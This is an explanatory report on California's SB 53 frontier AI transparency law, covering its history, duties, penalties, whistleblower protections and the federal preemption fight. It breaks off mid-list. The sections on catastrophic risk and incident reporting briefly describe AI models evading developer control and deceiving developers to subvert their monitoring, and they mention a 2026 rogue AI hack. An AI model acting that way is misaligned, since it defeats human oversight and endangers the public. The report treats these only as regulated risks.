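# California's frontier AI transparency law (SB 53) and the state's AI legislation under federal pressure

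## The December 2025 federal order and how SB 53 came about

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe.

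On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, look for ways to withhold money from states that have them, and prepare federal rules that would override them.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law that requires companies to publish and report information. California's legislature first tried a prescriptive law, one that tells companies what they must or must not do with their systems.

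### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through both houses. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests of whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a new state Board of Frontier Models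 would approve regulations updating the bill's scope.

The bill also required developers to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, and it gave legal protection to employees who raised concerns. SB 53 included much of this a year later.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation in its letter to Wiener opposing the bill.

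Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill's threshold, based on cost and computing power, could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He argued that any rules should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

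In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

### The working group and "trust but verify"

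Newsom then asked three experts to supply the analysis he had found missing: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse any bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that policymakers should draw on the companies' expertise while setting up independent ways to check their claims.

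Their case for this rested partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, and energy companies held internal findings on climate change that outsiders could not assess. Bommasani and colleagues said explicitly that they were not attributing the same motives to AI developers. They argued that the firm closest to a product knows most about its dangers, and that the public learns of them late if nobody requires the firm to share what it knows.

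The case also rested on uncertainty, since lawmakers may impose useless rules if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof. Bommasani and colleagues proposed easing this dilemma with rules that generate evidence: publication requirements, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

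### How SB 53 passed

Until July 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt it around the working group's report. According to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*, the amended bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Many of them had already promised to adopt such protocols voluntarily.

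The bill then shrank. Lawmakers amended it on 29 August and again on 5 September, a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes in its analysis of the bill, and the main ones were these:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
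| Revenue that triggers the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General could issue regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature each year |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |

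A smaller edit narrowed incident reporting. The July draft covered theft or unauthorized modification of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) that could lead to safety risks. The final text covers such an event only if it results in death or injury, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or injuries to 50, after a committee chair asked Wiener where the higher figure had come from.

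The loss of the audits matters most, because independent checking was the "verify" in the working group's motto. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the passages that a company redacts from its published safety plan, but SB 53 gives the state no such access. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions behind the amendments. The senator's office would not say who had asked for which change.

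The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate followed the next day by 29 to 8. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and labor unions and AI safety organizations supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry associations, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. In a joint letter, these three called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct violations, and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries sent to the state.

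They also objected to sorting developers by revenue. The working group had likewise cautioned in its report against thresholds based on company size, since small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 addresses this concern only partly. A developer with little revenue still has basic reporting duties once it trains a model above 10^26 operations, but the law doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Newsom had made much the same complaint about SB 1047, which used the same computing threshold. SB 53 met his objections mainly by requiring far less of developers.

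Anthropic, the only major developer to support the bill publicly, gave the same reason. In its endorsement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for using "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid for a fast-moving field and would soon have been outdated. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, since it already published the kinds of documents that SB 53 would require from its competitors. It still wanted the bill to go further, including by requiring more detail about developers' tests and letting regulators update the rules.

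Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 to propose that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he argued that federal bodies could run tests involving national security expertise that a state could not. SB 53 contains a narrower provision, which lets Cal OES designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative route to compliance only if they are at least as strict as the state's own. By August 2026 OpenAI had changed its position and asked California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported.

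Newsom signed the bill one year to the day after his veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government and as a model for the nation. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting demands.

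### Preemption and the federal order

The administration instead wanted to clear away state laws before any such national standard existed. It sought preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law. In its analysis of the order, the law firm Steptoe explains that preemption generally falls into three categories. Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state rules. Field preemption occurs when federal law covers a subject so fully that it leaves states no room to regulate. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both a state rule and a federal one, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.

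Congress can preempt state AI laws but twice declined to do so in 2025. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas sought a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them in that summer's budget bill, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Lawmakers later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), that second refusal prompted the administration to act alone.

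The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It then sets out six instruments, in this order:

1. **Litigation.** Within 30 days the Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its sole task is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.
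2. **A list of "onerous" laws.** Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names the onerous ones and those that the task force should consider.
3. **Money.** Within the same 90 days the Commerce Department must make states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The part in question is money for purposes other than building networks. All agencies must also consider whether they can reserve discretionary grants for states that pass no such laws or agree not to enforce them.
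4. **A federal disclosure standard.** Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
5. **Deception.** Within 90 days of the order the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must issue a policy statement. It has to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
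6. **A statute.** Two White House advisers must draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The order gives no deadline.

The order exempts some state laws, but only from what the advisers may propose to Congress. The exemptions cover laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and other topics may be added. Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that the exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

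None of the six instruments cancels a state law. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, preemption comes from statutes enacted by Congress or from rules an agency has issued under a clear grant of power from Congress. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the order also gives the Justice Department no new legal powers. Government lawyers who sue California must still persuade a court that its law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute or regulation. The state law remains in force until a court agrees or Congress passes a law that preempts it.

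Bullock doubted that the commerce argument would succeed. In a 2023 case about pork sales, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it purposely favors the state's own businesses over outsiders, and even proponents of the argument typically concede that the AI laws in dispute do not do that. He expected the threat to funding to have more effect, but mainly in small, rural states, which need the broadband money more than California does. The broadband program is worth $42.45 billion, and estimates put the share at stake above $21 billion.

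The passage of the order most relevant to SB 53 is the test for the Commerce Department's list. The evaluation must identify at least two kinds of law. The first kind requires AI models "to alter their truthful outputs", which SB 53 does not do. The second consists of laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information", where they do so "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment" or another part of the Constitution. Courts have long read the First Amendment to limit the government's power to compel people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. Because SB 53 is built on disclosure, it falls within the subject officials must examine, which is also the subject of the FCC proceeding. But a disclosure requirement meets the test only if it is unconstitutional, and the courts make the final decision on that, whatever the Commerce Department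 concludes.

A draft of the order that leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock took the deletion as a modest sign of restraint, and lowered the odds he gave of the administration going after SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

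## What SB 53 requires of AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added provisions to three state codes. Sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code set out developers' duties to publish and report. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code concerns CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and places no duties on developers.

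Lawmakers want CalCompute, a planned computing cluster, to give university researchers computing power closer to what large companies have. A 14-member consortium of academics, labor representatives, public interest advocates and technical experts must propose by 1 January 2027 how to build and run the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The law's CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

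### Which developers the law covers

Section 22757.11 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text.

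Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. If the company planned the fine-tuning from the start, it became a frontier developer when it began training, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power.

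The text is less clear if a second company does the fine-tuning. Computing power from the original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power that company has used or intends to use. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model could argue that it stayed below the threshold. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three industry groups asked lawmakers to clarify that the original developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The enacted text does not include that clarification.

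A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group therefore counts as large.

Few companies clearly met both thresholds when the law took effect. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. The Department of Technology's recommendations for changing the definitions are due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. In making them, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover and whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it.

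### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. Section 22757.11 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can arise while the developer is building, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

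- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Under Section 22757.16, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

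To explain the choice of dangers, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. LawAI pointed out that the definition does not cover a cyberattack that a human directs, however large the damage. It also would not clearly cover a model that threatened hundreds of deaths through separate events at different times, because the harm must arise from one incident.

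### The frontier AI framework

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework on their websites. Under Section 22757.12(a), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
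3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against unauthorized modification or transfer;
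8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must address every item, but the law sets no standard for any of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this freedom by arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It also lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make, and predicts that those choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

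A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice or state approval, so a company can weaken a commitment before explaining the change publicly.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Section 22757.12(c) requires the report to include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

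A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that many developers already publish with a new model.

Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. A model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report. The law does not define "substantially modified." Large developers set their own criteria for it in their frameworks, while smaller developers, which do not need a framework, have only the phrase itself as guidance.

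Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The industry groups argued that it would have been better not to require developers to disclose confidential information.

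### Reports to the state

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Section 22757.12(d) requires these summaries every three months unless the company notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when no transparency report exists.

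Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that the filings could become a formality, since companies must submit them even when nothing has changed. The flexible schedule may reduce the repetition. The larger problem is that the law requires Cal OES only to receive the summaries, keep them secure and limit access to staff who need them.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Section 22757.11 lists four kinds:

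- **Compromised weights.** Someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

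Under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI and that Senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have set a general deadline of 72 hours. Industry groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but SB 53 allows it to amend its report later. The state's report form is short and covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident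 involved internal use of a model.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, it must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify any company. LawAI noted that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior after an incident.

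### False statements, broken promises and penalties

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

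Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer not only to be truthful but also to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework promises that outside experts will test each model before release, a developer that skips the test breaks the law, even though SB 53 itself requires no such test. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. It also credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

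The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. Section 22757.15 applies it to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

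Some summaries give a much higher maximum fine. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, refers to fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. That was the maximum in an earlier version of the bill, but it is not in the enacted law.

For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but the law does not specify how to count them. A judge might have to decide whether a framework missing for 30 days was one violation or 30. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under this section. A company with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under SB 53.

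Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for offering no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### Whistleblower protection

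Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protected employees in every industry who report a violation of the law to the government or to a superior with authority to deal with it. SB 53 made this protection more useful to AI workers by imposing new legal duties on their employers. According to LawAI, any employee of a frontier developer is now protected from retaliation for reporting a misleading safety statement, a failure to file an incident report or a breach of the company's framework.

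SB 53 gives further protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under Section 1107.1, they can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, and must inform covered employees of their rights.

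Large developers must also set up an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI saw a gap in protection for employees who report a sincere but weakly supported concern and are then identified.

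An employee who sues must show that protected reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can order temporary relief quickly, an appeal does not suspend the order, and an employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. LawAI put the state's own fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation under the existing Labor Code, and thought an employee's lawsuit was more likely to deter a large company.

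Late amendments in September 2025 drew criticism for narrowing the bill's whistleblower protections. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and all employees who reported catastrophic risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which noted that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show that a safety problem could cause enough damage to qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with requiring internal channels and notices of employees' rights, but found its threshold of harm unprecedented in whistleblower law and criticized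 it for not specifying back pay or damages.

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them among those protected. The exclusion affects people whose job is to find dangers, such as outside evaluators and red-teamers, who try to make models misbehave. It is less clear which employees are covered. In the whistleblower sections, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. LawAI therefore thought that information security staff might be covered along with safety teams, but that a court may have to decide.

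Supporters of the final version defended it as a compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared leaks of trade secrets and public embarrassment, and that protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law. Wiener called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The newspaper wrote that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protected such reports, and covered contractors as well.

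SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which can lie entirely in the future. The enacted text therefore does not support the newspaper's other conclusion, that the law generally protects workers only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines who is a covered employee, not what they may report. The stronger criticism is that SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who reports a danger of 40 deaths, or an ordinary employee who reports a danger of 4,000, unless the company has also violated a law.

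### Disclosure duties and limits on conduct

A company whose model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train has quite different obligations depending on its revenue. The table covers two cases, in which the company and its affiliates had revenue of $400 million or $600 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Section | $400 million | $600 million | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report | 22757.12(c)(1) | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
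| Add summaries of risk assessments | 22757.12(c)(2) | No | Yes | Disclosure |
| Write and publish a framework | 22757.12(a) | No | Yes | Disclosure |
| Implement and follow the framework | 22757.12(a) | No | Yes | Conduct |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk | 22757.12(d) | No | Yes | Disclosure |
| Report critical safety incidents | 22757.13(c) | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e) | Yes | Yes | Conduct |
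| Avoid misleading statements about following the framework | 22757.12(e) | No | Yes | Conduct |
| Let covered employees report dangers without retaliation | Labor Code 1107.1(a) | Yes | Yes | Conduct |
| Run an anonymous internal channel | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | No | Yes | Conduct |

If the company earned $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, the heavier duties would begin in January 2027.

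Most of the conduct rules support disclosure. The bans on misleading statements help keep the published documents accurate, and the whistleblower rules help information come out when a company withholds it. Only the duty to follow the framework governs how a company tests, secures and releases its models, and the company writes that framework itself. A large developer that publishes a detailed framework still takes on legal obligations about its conduct. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break.

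### How SB 53 treats federal law

Several clauses anticipate federal rules. One of them, Section 22757.13(h), allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California. A developer that declares its intent to use this option complies with the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates state law, even if the standard is only guidance that no federal agency enforces. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

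The option does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) found the same limit in New York's frontier AI law, while Illinois also accepts equivalent federal rules on frameworks and audits. The firm suggested that such clauses could make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws, since a company could comply with both by following one set of rules. In California, this argument is strongest for incident reporting. A federal standard for publishing safety information, such as the one the December 2025 order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider, would qualify only if it also covered incidents.

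Under Section 5 of the bill, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A developer with a defense contract, for example, must still meet every SB 53 duty it can carry out without breaching that contract. Section 5 also overrides local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so companies do not face separate rules in each California city.

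Under the same section, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would have this effect anyway, and the provision does not imply that any existing federal law preempts SB 53. A severability clause could matter more in a lawsuit. If a court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments, for example, the rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers could remain in force.

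## How California's officials answered the federal order

California's officials were already opposing federal preemption when Trump signed the December 2025 order. On 21 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to the leaders of both houses of Congress to oppose using the annual defense bill to limit state AI laws. He wrote that such a limit would undermine rules such as the state's new reporting requirements for frontier models. In the letter, released by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), he asked that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

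On 11 December, shortly before the signing, Senator Scott Wiener and 19 other state lawmakers asked their counterparts in Congress to resist preemption. They also offered to help write federal AI legislation, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*.

### Legal and political objections in December 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom's statement on the day of the order was almost entirely political. He accused Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, of "running a con". His press release, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), listed state laws at risk, including those on frontier models, chatbots and deepfakes, but gave no legal ground for defending them.

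Other Californians made the legal case against the order. On 11 December, Representative Doris Matsui of Sacramento pointed out that Congress had repeatedly rejected preemption, and she called the threat to broadband money "illegal federal coercion" (Rep. Doris Matsui's office, *MATSUI STATEMENT ON TRUMP’S AI EXECUTIVE ORDER*, 2025). Representative Ted Lieu of Los Angeles County argued the next day that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REP LIEU Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI*, 2025).

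State legislators made both kinds of argument. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several AI bills, called the order "legally dubious and morally indefensible" and said it attacked the states' constitutional authority to protect their residents. Wiener argued that states had set safety rules for products for decades. He expected the Justice Department's new task force to consider SB 53 as a target, and promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

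Legal scholars agreed with Lieu's main point. Pat Parenteau of Vermont Law and Graduate School said that no federal law categorically preempts state AI rules (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). But Lieu's argument does not resolve the lawsuits, funding conditions and federal rules that the order calls for, and California needs a separate response to each.

Matsui's objection concerned funding for the broadband program, which Congress had authorized. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Northey and Clark that under Supreme Court precedent, a president acting alone cannot change the conditions of grants to states after the fact.

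State Senator Josh Becker, a Menlo Park Democrat, had co-authored a law on companion chatbots that was about to take effect, and only part of it concerned children. According to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, he wondered whether the order's child safety exemption covered the rest, and predicted "massive confusion in the industry". The exemption does not protect either part from a federal lawsuit.

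In a 15 December statement from his office, *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025), State Senator Josh Becker accused corporate interests and Washington of trying to dictate the terms of innovation. He wanted the federal government to adopt California's rules instead of attacking them.

### Bonta's decision to wait

Bonta did not sue when Trump signed the order. On 12 December he said it was too early to decide on legal action, because his office does not sue "until there's action that we can take". His office had often sued the administration, and KQED counted 49 lawsuits that year. Federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and the order's instructions to prepare lawsuits and lists had not yet cost California any money or blocked any of its laws.

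He used letters and formal comments instead. On 18 December he joined 23 attorneys general in a comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In September, before the order, the FCC had opened an inquiry into whether state AI laws might effectively prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services. A 1996 statute bars states from doing that.

The attorneys general replied that the inquiry was too vague to support any agency action. They also argued that the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws because AI is an information service, which the FCC has no authority to regulate. The second argument matters for SB 53 because, if it is correct, the FCC also could not adopt the disclosure standard that the December order told it to consider.

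When he announced the comment, Bonta said he opposed "any effort" to block states from making and enforcing sensible AI rules (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

### What the officials wanted from Congress

In 2026 Bonta applied the same principle to one federal bill after another. In February he backed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which preserved the states' authority, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta* (2026) explained. He opposed two other bills:

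- **The KIDS Act.** This bill would have preempted state laws on AI chatbots and other online dangers to children. Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general against it on 26 May and again asked for a floor, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026).
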